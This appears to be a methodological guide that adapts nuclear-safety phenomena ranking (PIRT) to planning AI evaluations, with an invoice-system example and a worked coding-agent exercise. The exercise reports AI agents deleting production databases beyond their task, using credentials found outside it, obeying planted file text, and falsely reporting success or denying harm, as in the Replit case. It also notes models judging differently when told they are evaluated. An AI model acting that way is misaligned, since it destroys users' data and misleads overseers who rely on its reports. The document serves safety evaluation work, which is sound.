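Some phenomena can be ranked by importance even though they have no likelihood. For example, the company's daily spending cap is always in force, so it makes no sense to ask how often it occurs, but removing it could greatly increase the money at risk.

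Without a fixed rule, the fire panel treated likelihood inconsistently. One panelist gave hydrogen cyanide, a poisonous gas, medium importance because the cabinet might contain no materials that produce it, although the gas would have a major impact if it did. But the panel unanimously gave high importance to fire spreading beyond the cabinet because it would matter greatly if it happened. The medium vote combined doubt about likelihood with a clear view of severity. "Uncertain: high if the cabinet contains such materials, low if not" would have been more useful, because someone could then have checked the materials. Members of an AI panel should rank importance at the frequency they expect. If they can't estimate the frequency, they should vote "uncertain" and say what rank would follow from each possibility.

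The panel also needs a rule for safeguards. For the same fire, five panelists ranked carbon monoxide high and two ranked it low. The two who ranked it low assumed that the operators' breathing equipment would work, and some of the others refused to rely on it. For the invoice system, panelists could rank each behavior assuming the safeguards work as specified, and rank the failure of each safeguard in its own row.

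### Combining seven votes

Scoring high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1 and reporting the average is misleading, as the following table shows. The first two rows are invented, and the other two are votes from the control-room fire exercise.

| Votes | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 high, 3 low | 2.14 | High |
| 1 high, 6 medium | 2.14 | Medium |
| 3 high, 2 medium, 2 low (hydrogen cyanide) | 2.14 | Medium |
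| 3 high, 1 medium, 3 low (fire spreading across the carpet) | 2.00 | Medium |

Three of these panels have the same average. The panel with six medium votes is nearly unanimous, the one with four high and three low votes is split, and the one on hydrogen cyanide has no clear view.

The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 make the step from low to medium equal to the step from medium to high, which the definitions do not support. If high counted as 9, medium as 3 and low as 1, the same ratings would no longer produce a tie. The split panel would average 5.6 and the panel that nearly agrees would average 3.9.

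The median, the middle of the seven votes when they are put in order, avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the ranks. It can still mislead when it is the only figure in the table. For the carpet, the median is medium although only one of the seven panelists voted medium. In the panel with four highs and three lows, one changed vote would move the median from high to low. Because the NRC's levels follow the majority, that vote would also drop a poorly understood phenomenon from Level 1 to Level 4. A sponsor who sees only the level would not know that one vote had decided it.

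An average cannot represent "uncertain" votes. Four fire panelists ranked the influence of the open-grate ceiling high, and two voted "uncertain". If "high" counts as 3, scoring "uncertain" as 2 would give an average of 2.67, as if those two panelists had expected a secondary effect. Leaving their votes out would give 3, as if nobody had doubts.

The table should report the number of votes for each rank, the number of "uncertain" votes and abstentions, the median of the ranked votes, and the reasons given. An entry for the invoice system might read: "Clerk skims the log: 4 high, 3 low; median high. Those who voted high expect most errors to be visible only in the log. Those who voted low expect unpaid suppliers to complain within a week." The evaluation team can check how quickly suppliers complain, and the result should lead one side to change its votes.

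Recording panelists' reasons also shows when someone has answered a different question from the one asked. On how people sense the control-room fire, three panelists voted high and three medium. One medium voter explained that, as an engineer, they tried to weed out human behavior and would put more effort into mechanical sensors. That is a view about where to spend research money, and it doesn't show that human senses have less effect on when operators leave the room. The NRC listed the phenomenon among the priorities despite the tie, and readers can judge that decision because the NRC published the votes and reasons.

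The fuel panel also reported vote counts and reasons, because more than 20 people could not reach a single rank for each phenomenon by debate. The NRC continued this practice in its 2024 exercise on fuel fragments, in which a panel assessed importance, knowledge and the related uncertainty. The draft report included appendices with the panel's votes, according to the contents list in King (2024), *Summary of the February 26 to 27, 2024, Phenomenon Identification and Ranking*.

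### Comparing phenomena in pairs

Some early reactor rankings used the analytic hierarchy process, a method devised by T. L. Saaty. An analyst compares phenomena two at a time and judges how many times more important one is than the other. A calculation then turns the judgments into weights that add up to 1. Dimenna and Larson (1990) explain the method in *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* and apply it to a reactor that loses the water supply to its steam generators.

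Suppose a panelist compares three phenomena in the invoice system: misread account numbers (A), false notes in memory (B) and digits lost in conversion (C). The panelist judges A to be 3 times as important as B and 5 times as important as C, and B to be twice as important as C. For each phenomenon, the analyst calculates the geometric mean of its three ratios by multiplying them and taking the cube root. The three ratios include a 1 for the phenomenon compared with itself.

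| Item | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Each weight is the item's geometric mean divided by 3.80, the sum of all three means. With three items, this gives the same weights as the more complicated calculation that Dimenna and Larson used.

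The method also checks whether a panelist's judgments are consistent. If A is 3 times B and B is twice C, A should be 6 times C, but the panelist said 5. Dimenna and Larson measure inconsistency relative to that of random answers, with 0 meaning perfect consistency. Here the measure is below 0.01, so the discrepancy is trivial. A panelist could also judge A to be 3 times B, B 3 times C, and C 3 times A. All three weights would then be equal, which looks like a tie, and only the consistency measure would show the contradiction.

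Comparing every pair in a list of *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so 40 phenomena need 780. The 1,047 phenomena from Fukushima would need 547,581, which would take a full-time worker more than four years at one minute each. Analysts avoid this by comparing components first and then the phenomena within each component. If the 40 phenomena are split evenly among eight components, the total falls to 108 comparisons. However, the grouping affects the result. If the panel gives the memory component a low weight, a dangerous phenomenon within it will have a low weight too.

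The choice of numerical scale can also change the ranking. Dimenna and Larson used the method to choose among three cars by price, comfort and dealer service. On a scale from 1 to 9, car C led car B by 0.24 to 0.23. When they translated the same verbal judgments to a scale from 1 to 5, car B led by 0.29 to 0.28. They concluded that such small differences do not justify ranking one item above another.

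In *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis*, Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh used the method for an experiment that simulated a large pipe break. They argue that people can compare up to four or five items well, but do increasingly badly with more. They also found the method helpful because they had few experts, but in the end they converted the weights back to high, medium and low.

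For an AI panel, pairwise comparison is probably best kept for a handful of phenomena that have already ranked high, when the team can't test them all. The weights can't replace the original ranks because they are only relative, so even among three trivial phenomena, one will have the largest weight.

### Ranking by sensitivity study

Different panels can produce different tables for nearly the same accident. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues compared several tables for a large pipe break in similar reactors and saw the differences between their lists of phenomena as a serious problem. Some engineers have therefore tried to replace opinion with calculation.

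Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, propose ranking processes by their effect within the system code. They wanted to know how uncertain the code's predictions were, which requires running it many times with different inputs, but they could vary only a few inputs. Buongiorno and Yurko describe the procedure in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*. A quick top-down step uses the code's main equations, with every parameter at its standard value, to find the dominant phenomena. A bottom-up step then identifies which parameters in the formulas for those phenomena contribute most to the uncertainty. Finally, a statistical screening removes parameters that have little influence.

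They tested the procedure on a reactor that loses all its main feedwater. Yurko (2014), in *Uncertainty quantification in safety codes using a Bayesian approach*, built fast approximations of the system code for the parameters that remained. He narrowed the range of likely parameter values using results from earlier separate-effects tests, which study one phenomenon, and integral tests, which study a whole system.

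A ranking made by varying the inputs to a simulation code can cover only the phenomena included in the code. If the programmers left out the effect of salt on molten fuel, varying the inputs will not reveal that seawater matters.

For their molten-core study, *Elaboration of a Phenomena Identification Ranking Table (PIRT)*, Fichot and colleagues asked code developers for answers based on existing sensitivity studies. Differences in reactor design or in the experts' choice of models explained some of the disagreements between developers. The researchers treated the rest as signs that the phenomena were poorly understood. Every parameter had an impact of 10–20% on the risk that a thinned vessel wall would fail, which they took as a sign of too little research rather than proof that the parameters were about equally important.

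The equivalent for an AI system is to change one condition and measure how the outcome changes. A team could remove the system's permission to read old emails, instruct it to ask a clerk about unclear numbers, or clear its memory more often. The team would run the same test invoices before and after the change and compare the number of wrongful payments. This has one advantage over the reactor studies, which is that the team runs the actual system instead of a simulation. The clerks, fraudsters and bank will usually still be simulated.

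A careful experiment of this kind can show that a condition changes the outcome, for one version of the system and one set of test invoices. It doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model. If removing email access cuts wrongful payments by 40%, email access is highly important in that test, regardless of how the panel voted.

Each change must alter only the factor being tested, though. Adding an instruction also makes the text longer and may draw attention to account numbers generally, so the team should try several wordings and compare them with an irrelevant instruction of the same length. Removing a tool may lead the system to use another one for the same purpose, which would make access to the first tool look less important than it is. The method works best for features of the system's surroundings, which testers can change one at a time.

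Interactions between conditions can defeat it. Suppose the team runs 1,000 invoices with smudged account numbers under four arrangements:

| | No instruction to ask a clerk | Instruction to ask a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory kept** | 40 wrongful payments | 37 |
| **Memory cleared** | 38 | 10 |

Adding the instruction alone prevents 3 wrongful payments, and clearing the memory alone prevents 2. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 9, so a team that tested one change at a time would probably rank both low. Making both changes prevents 30. This could be because false notes in memory supply a wrong but legible account number, which leaves the system with no unclear digits to ask about. If the team only clears the memory, the system guesses the smudged digits. Either problem is enough to cause a wrongful payment, so fixing only one has little effect.

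Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten on/off conditions have 1,024 combinations, so testing each on 1,000 invoices would take more than a million runs. Testing only pairs still leaves 45 to test. The panel can reduce the work by using the links it recorded between entries to identify which conditions it expects to interact. The ranking then still depends partly on expert judgment, because the team will miss any strong interaction that no panelist thought of.

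The panel can therefore rank the whole list, while the team runs sensitivity tests on phenomena that drew split or "uncertain" votes and whose conditions it can change. If a test contradicts the panel, the panelists should vote again after seeing the result. They may accept it or point out that the test invoices were too easy for the phenomenon to appear.

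## Turning the rankings into an evaluation plan

Once the ranks are final, the evaluation team has to choose a test for each phenomenon or decide against testing it.

### The importance-knowledge grid

The two ranks place each phenomenon in one cell of a grid, and different cells call for different work.

| | High knowledge | Medium knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High importance** | Standard test with a pass mark | Standard test with a pass mark, plus work on the specific gap | Research into the measure itself, plus precautions in deployment |
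| **Medium importance** | Existing results, if they fit the scenario | Small test, if the budget allows | Exploratory test |
| **Low importance** | Recorded reason and light check | Recorded reason and light check | Recorded reason and light check |
| **Uncertain importance** | Cheap exploratory test, then a new rank | Cheap exploratory test, then a new rank | Cheap exploratory test, then a new rank |

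A pass mark should come from the figure of merit. Suppose the invoice company handles 80 invoices a month with a smudged account number. If the finance director will accept one wrongful payment a month from misread numbers, the system may pay the wrong account on at most 1.25% of smudged invoices. A pass mark of 1% leaves a small margin. The panel gave misread numbers a medium knowledge level because testers had compared test results with real work only for printed invoices. The team can fill that gap by leaving the clerk in charge for another month and counting her corrections on scanned invoices.

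The team should set the pass mark before it sees any results. In *General Concepts for Experimental Validation of ASCI Code Applications*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf (2002) say that the plan for an experiment to check nuclear weapons simulations should define the measure and, ideally, what counts as passing or failing. If finding a suitable measure is itself research, that should be stated in the plan.

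That research is the main task for a priority phenomenon. Suppose the system gives false reasons for payments in its log, and the panel ranks this as highly important because the clerk relies on those reasons. If two observers can't agree on which reasons are false, a larger test will only produce more disputed results. The team should have both observers label the same hundred log entries, discuss the differences and rewrite the definition until they mostly agree. Meanwhile, the company can have the clerk check payments against the invoices instead of relying on the logged reasons.

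If the definition is clear but the rate varies, the team should find out which changes in wording or scoring cause the variation. If the rate is steady but may not hold in real work, the team needs data from real work.

The panel needs to record why it ranked a phenomenon low in importance, because the reason may stop being true. A misread invoice date might rank low because the company pays every invoice on arrival. If the company later starts paying on the due date, a misread date could lead to a late fee. A light check, such as reading twenty log entries a month, may reveal such a change even if nobody reported it to the panel.

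### Phenomena that nobody can measure yet

Some priority phenomena have no usable test, so the exercise needs to allow "not yet measurable" as a result. Otherwise, teams will be tempted to assign the nearest available benchmark because an empty row looks like unfinished work, even though that benchmark may measure something else.

Nuclear engineers have a similar category. *Verification and Validation Strategy for LWRS Tools* (Stoots, Larson and colleagues, 2012) suggests sorting the issues from a PIRT by how well a computer model handles them. One of its five groups is for issues that the model can compute but no experiment can measure. When an AI panel has an issue that no experiment can measure, it usually has no model to compute the answer either.

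For example, the invoice system and a supplier's AI system might gradually adapt to each other, so that small overcharges become routine. To test for this, a tester would need to know which AI systems the suppliers use, how those systems change and how long the adaptation takes. The entry should explain why no test is possible yet, what research would make one possible, what precaution applies until then, and when the panel will review it. In this case, the precaution might be comparing prices with signed contracts every month.

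"Not yet measurable" differs from "not tested", which applies when a test exists but the team lacks the time or money to run it. A sponsor can fix that shortage with a larger budget. Under the finance director's decision statement, either result rules out immediate payment but leaves her other two options open.

### The validation matrix

Nuclear engineers plan tests with a validation matrix, which has phenomena as rows and experiments as columns. Stoots and colleagues describe how international working groups built such matrices for reactor accidents. The groups listed and ranked the phenomena, chose test types, found facilities that could reproduce the phenomena, and selected experiments from those facilities. They then marked each combination as suitable, of limited suitability or unsuitable.

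The columns include both separate-effects and integral tests. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, such as steam reacting with a piece of cladding, which makes the test cheaper and easier to control but can distort the result. For example, Stoots and colleagues mention German experimenters who mixed radioactive products with uranium oxide, heated the mixture and measured what escaped, but got results that did not represent real fuel.

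For integral tests, engineers in Idaho built the Loss of Fluid Test facility, a 55-megawatt reactor that imitated a 1,000-megawatt commercial one. It ran from 1976 to 1985. Tests on this scale show how phenomena interact, but they are expensive, and engineers may struggle to tell which phenomenon caused a result.

The first international matrix, published in 1987, emphasized integral tests because its planners assumed that developers of system codes would already have made enough comparisons with separate-effects data. According to course material from IAEA-ICTP (2007), this was unrealistic, and analysts still needed such comparisons. A second matrix, for separate-effects tests, followed. It covers 67 phenomena and 1,094 tests, with at least three facilities for each phenomenon (IAEA-ICTP, 2007). Using several facilities makes it less likely that analysts will mistake a quirk of one facility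 for a general property of reactors.

Stoots and colleagues show the balance as a pyramid, with more than 200 basic experiments and analyses at the bottom, then 100 separate-effects tests, 16 integral tests and, at the top, 2 sets of power plant data.

A well-built matrix can still cover the wrong scenario. The early integral tests in Idaho concentrated on the complete break of a large pipe, which engineers then considered the worst case. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reactor safety programs worldwide turned to smaller breaks with complications such as a loss of outside power.

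### From a ranking to a research program

The spent fuel pool exercise shows how a ranking can affect later experiments. Experts from 23 organizations in 15 countries drew up a table for each of three phases of an accident, listing 31, 38 and 61 phenomena. They identified 18 different phenomena as research priorities.

The NEA then considered what kind of test each priority needed. About half of the priorities concerned the flow of water and heat in the pool, and most of these required large, costly integral tests, so the NEA expected slow progress. Three concerned chemical reactions between the cladding and a mixture of steam and air, which fairly simple separate-effects tests could address. Engineers could use the results to improve existing system codes within a reasonable time.

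One program that followed, POLCA, began in April 2024 and is due to run until March 2028 on a budget of €2.8 million. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *POLCA, The Pool during Loss of Cooling Accident*, the program addresses some of the gaps that the PIRT and an earlier status report identified. It uses one facility on the scale of a single fuel assembly and another, called MIDI, that uses 189 heating elements to imitate a whole pool.

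Earlier work at MIDI shows why a pool needs integral tests. *MIDI, a Facility Dedicated to Study the Thermal Hydraulic Characteristics* describes three competing ways that water turns to vapor during the accident: evaporation at the surface, boiling on the fuel assemblies, and flashing into steam as superheated water rises. A test of only one of these would have missed how they compete.

The NEA notes that existing or planned programs already covered quite a few of the priorities, and that many panelists were involved in those programs or knew of them. Panelists may have ranked familiar problems higher. AI researchers on a panel could do the same, so the sponsor should check whether the priorities match the panelists' current projects more closely than the recorded reasons justify.

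### The AI counterparts

An AI evaluation team can draw on at least six kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the invoice system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted behavioral test | 300 smudged invoices, one at a time | Leaves out memory, clerks and other parts of the job |
| Model deliberately trained to show a fault | A copy trained to use any password it finds, to see whether the test catches it | A planted fault may be easier to catch than a natural one |
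| Long simulated task | A full day of 400 invoices, with a mailbox, a fraudster and a fake bank | Expensive; causes are hard to separate |
| Audit | An outsider reads logs and settings and questions staff, without a fixed script | Finds problems but seldom gives a rate |
| Trial with human users | Clerks review a log that contains planted errors | People may read more carefully when they know someone is watching |
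| Monitoring of deployment | A count of payments that suppliers or the bank dispute | Misses errors that nobody notices, and finds others only after the harm |

Targeted tests most closely match separate-effects tests, and long simulated tasks most closely match integral tests. Deployment records correspond to data from power plants. A model with a planted fault is more like a known weight used to check a scale. If the password test catches the faulty copy in only 6 of 20 runs, a clean result for the real system is weak evidence that it lacks the fault.

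Part of a matrix for the invoice system might look like this:

| Phenomenon | Targeted test | Simulated day | Trial with clerks | Deployment records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads an account number | Suitable | Limited | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Uses credentials without permission | Limited | Suitable | Unsuitable | Limited |
| Leaves a false note in memory | Limited | Suitable | Unsuitable | Limited |
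| Clerk skims the log | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable | Limited |
| Adapts to a supplier's AI system | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Limited |

The last row has no suitable test, which supports the verdict "not yet measurable". The simulated day covers two phenomena well and a third in part, so it may be worth running. It would also expose interactions. If the system pays 1% of smudged invoices incorrectly in the targeted test and 4% in the simulated day, something else in the day's work is probably adding errors. The team can then design a smaller test to find it.

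### Choosing cyber tests from real attacks

Google DeepMind has done part of this mapping for cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI making attacks cheaper, and that testers should focus on the stages where attackers now spend the most. They analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types, including phishing and malware.

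To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google about thirteen major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated the working days and other costs it would take a typical Google security expert to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

Preparing the malicious tools, which security specialists call weaponization, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for an average of 36% of the cost. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Exploitation, or using a flaw to break in, accounted for about 10%. On these averages, an AI system that halved the cost of weaponization would save an attacker more than one that made exploitation free.

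The researchers then chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that drew on the bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of them. It succeeded in 40% of attempts to avoid detection or use related skills, but only 6.25% of attempts to exploit flaws. Existing evaluations had focused much more on exploitation. The model's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method helped the researchers find a neglected area that a general hacking score would have hidden.

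In PIRT terms, the cost of an attack is the figure of merit, and a stage's share of that cost is its importance. The framework does not rank knowledge separately. Its cost estimates also come from one company's staff and describe how people attacked in the past. If AI greatly lowers the cost of weaponization, the bottlenecks will shift to other stages, and Rodriguez and colleagues plan for the new estimates this will require.

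Evaluators also need to know how a solve rate relates to harm before they can set a pass mark. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this relationship in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Cybersecurity experts considered five increasingly hard hacking tasks from Cybench. For each task, they estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with a model that could solve that task but none harder.

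Without AI, the group's assumed chance of success was 25%. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The experts disagreed widely and had only 15 minutes per task. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. A pass mark based on such estimates would be very rough. The invoice company can avoid this step because it can count wrongful payments directly.

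### What public benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks take little effort to run, so a team will want to know how much of its matrix they can fill. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked six well-known benchmarks against the capabilities and tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice. A language model sorted all 194,955 questions into the Code's categories, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

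Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them. The researchers also grouped the categories under the Code's four main systemic risks. One question can count toward more than one risk.

| Systemic risk | Share of all questions | What the questions mostly concern |
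|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 104,640 on false statements; only 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.7% | 1,857 on harmful use of capabilities in general; only 17 on these weapons |
| Cyber offense | 0.8% | 1,353 on lawlessness; only 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 813 on misalignment, mostly from philosophy exams |

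The counts are too high a measure of coverage, even where coverage looks good. Most of the questions on false statements are ordinary exam questions, and a model that gets one wrong may simply not know the answer. The philosophy questions test whether a model knows ethical theories, which is weak evidence about how it will act.

These gaps exist in the six benchmarks, but not necessarily in the whole field. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and their six include neither specialized hacking tests such as Cybench nor developers' private evaluations. They conclude that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own. A team filling in a matrix should read a sample of a benchmark's questions before marking it as suitable, because its name and number of questions can both be misleading.

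### Does the test measure the phenomenon?

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts assessed it in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so for the rest, readers could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. Reviewers who checked the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

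Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations, and two in particular would change how the invoice company tests its system:

- **Measure only the phenomenon.** If the system must return each account number in a strict format, a formatting mistake may count as a misreading. The team should score the two separately.
- **Use a representative sample.** Questions from an exam that bans calculators have convenient numbers, so they don't show how a model handles awkward ones. Clean, typed invoices are unrepresentative in the same way.

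Statistics can help with validity too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing should give related scores, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things should be distinguishable. Suppose the team runs two password tests and a reading test on ten models. If the password scores rise and fall with the reading scores but not with each other, the password tests are probably measuring how well the models read.

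Even a valid test may fail to predict what happens in deployment, and direct evidence on this is scarce. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) presents a benchmark of 37 behaviors but leaves it to future work to compare scores with incident reports and user complaints. Other 2026 research gives reasons for caution:

- In simulations with groups of AI agents, *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found that safety results in English did not carry over reliably to other languages.
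- Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that one sentence about being evaluated changed many models' judgments about starting a war.
- *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a finite set of behavioral tests gives no information about behavior outside the conditions it covers.

The invoice company can collect its own evidence before it changes any permissions. For a month, the system drafts payments as before and the clerk corrects them. If the targeted test predicted one wrong account number in 100 smudged invoices and the clerk corrects five in 80, the test is probably too easy. This comparison works for common errors, but it gives little evidence about rare fraud or about what the system will do once the clerk no longer checks every draft.

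### Dividing a fixed budget

The grid shows what kind of work each phenomenon needs, but the total will usually exceed the budget. A team with a fixed number of working days could divide them in this order:

1. **Hold back a reserve**, perhaps a fifth, to repeat surprising results and test phenomena that turn up along the way.
2. **Run the cheap exploratory tests first.** They can move a phenomenon of uncertain importance to another row before the team spends much on it.
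3. **Account for every phenomenon of high importance.** Each gets a small test, an existing result that fits the scenario, or an explicit "not tested" or "not yet measurable".
4. **Set aside enough for one integral test.** If the phenomena compete for money one at a time, nobody will pay to study their interactions.
5. **Spend the rest where it is most likely to change the decision.**

For the fifth step, the team can estimate a test's value per day as *p* × *L* / *c*, where *p* is the probability that the result will change the decision, *L* is the loss that the change would prevent, and *c* is the number of days the test takes. A four-day test with a 10% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss is worth $1,250 per day. A one-day test with a 2% chance of preventing a $20,000 loss is worth $400 per day, so the longer test should come first. Because the inputs are guesses, the team should ignore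 small differences between the values. The formula is most useful for spotting tests that should get none of this budget because *p* is zero, meaning the finance director would make the same choice whatever the result.

The team should recalculate as results come in, because more trials of the same kind bring diminishing returns. Halving the margin of error on a rate takes about four times as many trials.

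It should also write down when each test will stop:

- **Pass:** the system completes the planned number of trials with no more failures than the plan allows.
- **Fail:** the failures exceed that limit. The team can stop at once and spend the remaining days on a safeguard.
- **Faulty measure:** a second team follows the same instructions and gets a very different rate. The first team stops counting and works on the measure. If it uses up the days set aside for that, it reports "not yet measurable".
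- **Settled decision:** another result has already ruled out the option that the test was meant to support.
- **Deadline:** time runs out before any other rule applies, and the result is "not tested".

The team must not loosen the pass rule during the test. To show with 95% confidence that the system pays wrongly on fewer than 1% of smudged invoices, the team needs about 300 trials without a failure, or about 473 trials if the plan allows one failure. If the team plans for 300 trials and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, the chance of a false pass when the true rate is exactly 1% rises from about 5% to 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it more. A team that may want to allow one failure should choose the 473-trial plan at the start.

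## A worked exercise for a coding agent

This exercise follows one system from the decision to the test plan. The company, its rates and the panel's votes are invented, but the incidents and published measurements are real.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by running commands. The company's 50 developers use one for about 10,000 sessions a year, where a session is one task from the request to the agent's final message. So far the agent can read but not change the production systems, which are the live databases and servers that customers depend on. The head of engineering has to decide by June 1 whether to release a version that can change them. She can grant write access as proposed, grant it with extra safeguards, or refuse it.

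The figure of merit is the number of irreversible destructive actions per 10,000 sessions that the user did not authorize. She will tolerate a rate of 1, which is about one such action a year.

### Incidents behind the scenario

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent then fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Vanlightly recounts that the user tried it and got his data back.

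In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Euronews (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Writing for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that worked for the whole account. Customers who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an API that deleted the data immediately. Railway later recovered the database and added the 48-hour delay to that API.

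*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

The company calls a loss irreversible if it cannot restore the data within seven days. By that definition, the Replit deletion would not count, although it might have if the user had believed the agent. The July 2026 case would count if the rest of the data was never restored.

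"Authorized" needs a definition too. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that deleted tables from production databases during debugging. It treats both deletions as authorized and harmless because the developers had just created the tables as scratch copies and meant to rebuild them. A click on a permission prompt is harder to classify. If every click counted as authorization, deletions that users approved without reading the prompt would never add to the figure of merit. The company therefore counts a deletion as authorized only if it is part of the task the user set.

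### Ten phenomena

Public incidents can help a panel list phenomena but not estimate how often they occur. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They warn that the records cannot show how often agents fail, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Of these records, 92 are safety failures that no attacker triggered. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having authority that nobody checked (21).

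Six of the panel's ten phenomena can lead the agent to take a destructive step:

- **Mistakes production for a test copy.** Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of agent and model on routine operations tasks. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents that acted hit a wrong target 9.6% of the time. With the vaguest instructions, they did so 75.1% of the time. They were also about as likely to act when a mistake would spread through a shared or production system as when it would stay contained. The strongest models were not in the study.
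- **Misreads the scope of an instruction.** *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a request to prepare a directory "for a clean run", which an agent could interpret too broadly. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never exceeded its task when the prompt included a statement of consent, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without the statement.
- **Forces past an error to finish.** *InfraBench* (2026) records agents that deleted live database copies during repairs, and one that wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault.
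- **Loses an early instruction in a long session.** *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an assistant that deleted a user's emails without approval. She believed that it had lost her instruction to wait when it summarized its conversation history.
- **Mishandles a path or a link between folders.** An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the path of a user's home directory wrong and deleted the directory, according to the same paper. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports another case.
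- **Obeys text planted in a file.** Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline and ran five current models on them. In the rebuilds with untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 sessions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%.

The other four affect whether the agent can reach production, or whether a destructive step ends in a permanent loss:

- **Uses credentials from outside its task**, as the agent did at PocketOS.
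- **User approves without reading.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a clearly dangerous command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.
- **Reports success falsely.** In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Wang and colleagues found that the final message omitted or denied the harm. A user who believes such a message may notice the loss after the last good backup has expired.
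- **Has a route with no undo**, such as the Railway interface.

### The votes

Seven panelists vote on each phenomenon, using the importance scale and the overall knowledge level described earlier. The table gives their votes after discussion as high/medium/low, with the median.

| Phenomenon | Importance votes | Median | Knowledge votes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes production for a test copy | 7/0/0 | High | 0/3/4 | Low |
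| Misreads the scope of an instruction | 5/2/0 | High | 0/5/2 | Medium |
| Forces past an error to finish | 2/5/0 | Medium | 0/1/6 | Low |
| Loses an early instruction | 1/5/1 | Medium | 0/2/5 | Low |
| Mishandles a path or link | 0/5/2 | Medium | 4/3/0 | High |
| Obeys text planted in a file | 1/4/2 | Medium | 1/5/1 | Medium |
| Uses credentials from outside its task | 6/1/0 | High | 0/2/5 | Low |
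| User approves without reading | 4/0/3 | High | 1/5/1 | Medium |
| Reports success falsely | 2/4/1 | Medium | 0/6/1 | Medium |
| Has a route with no undo | 2/4/1 | Medium | 5/2/0 | High |

Discussion resolved a split over lost instructions, which four panelists had first rated high and three had rated low. The high voters were thinking of the deleted emails. The low voters doubted that remembering a rule would have stopped the agent, and cited an experiment by Wang and colleagues on incidents that the models had often repeated. When the user's message restated the rule, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions. Without any change, the rate was 85% to 98%, measured across a somewhat wider set of incidents. Both sides accepted that a remembered instruction would prevent some deletions but not most of them, and five panelists changed their votes to medium.

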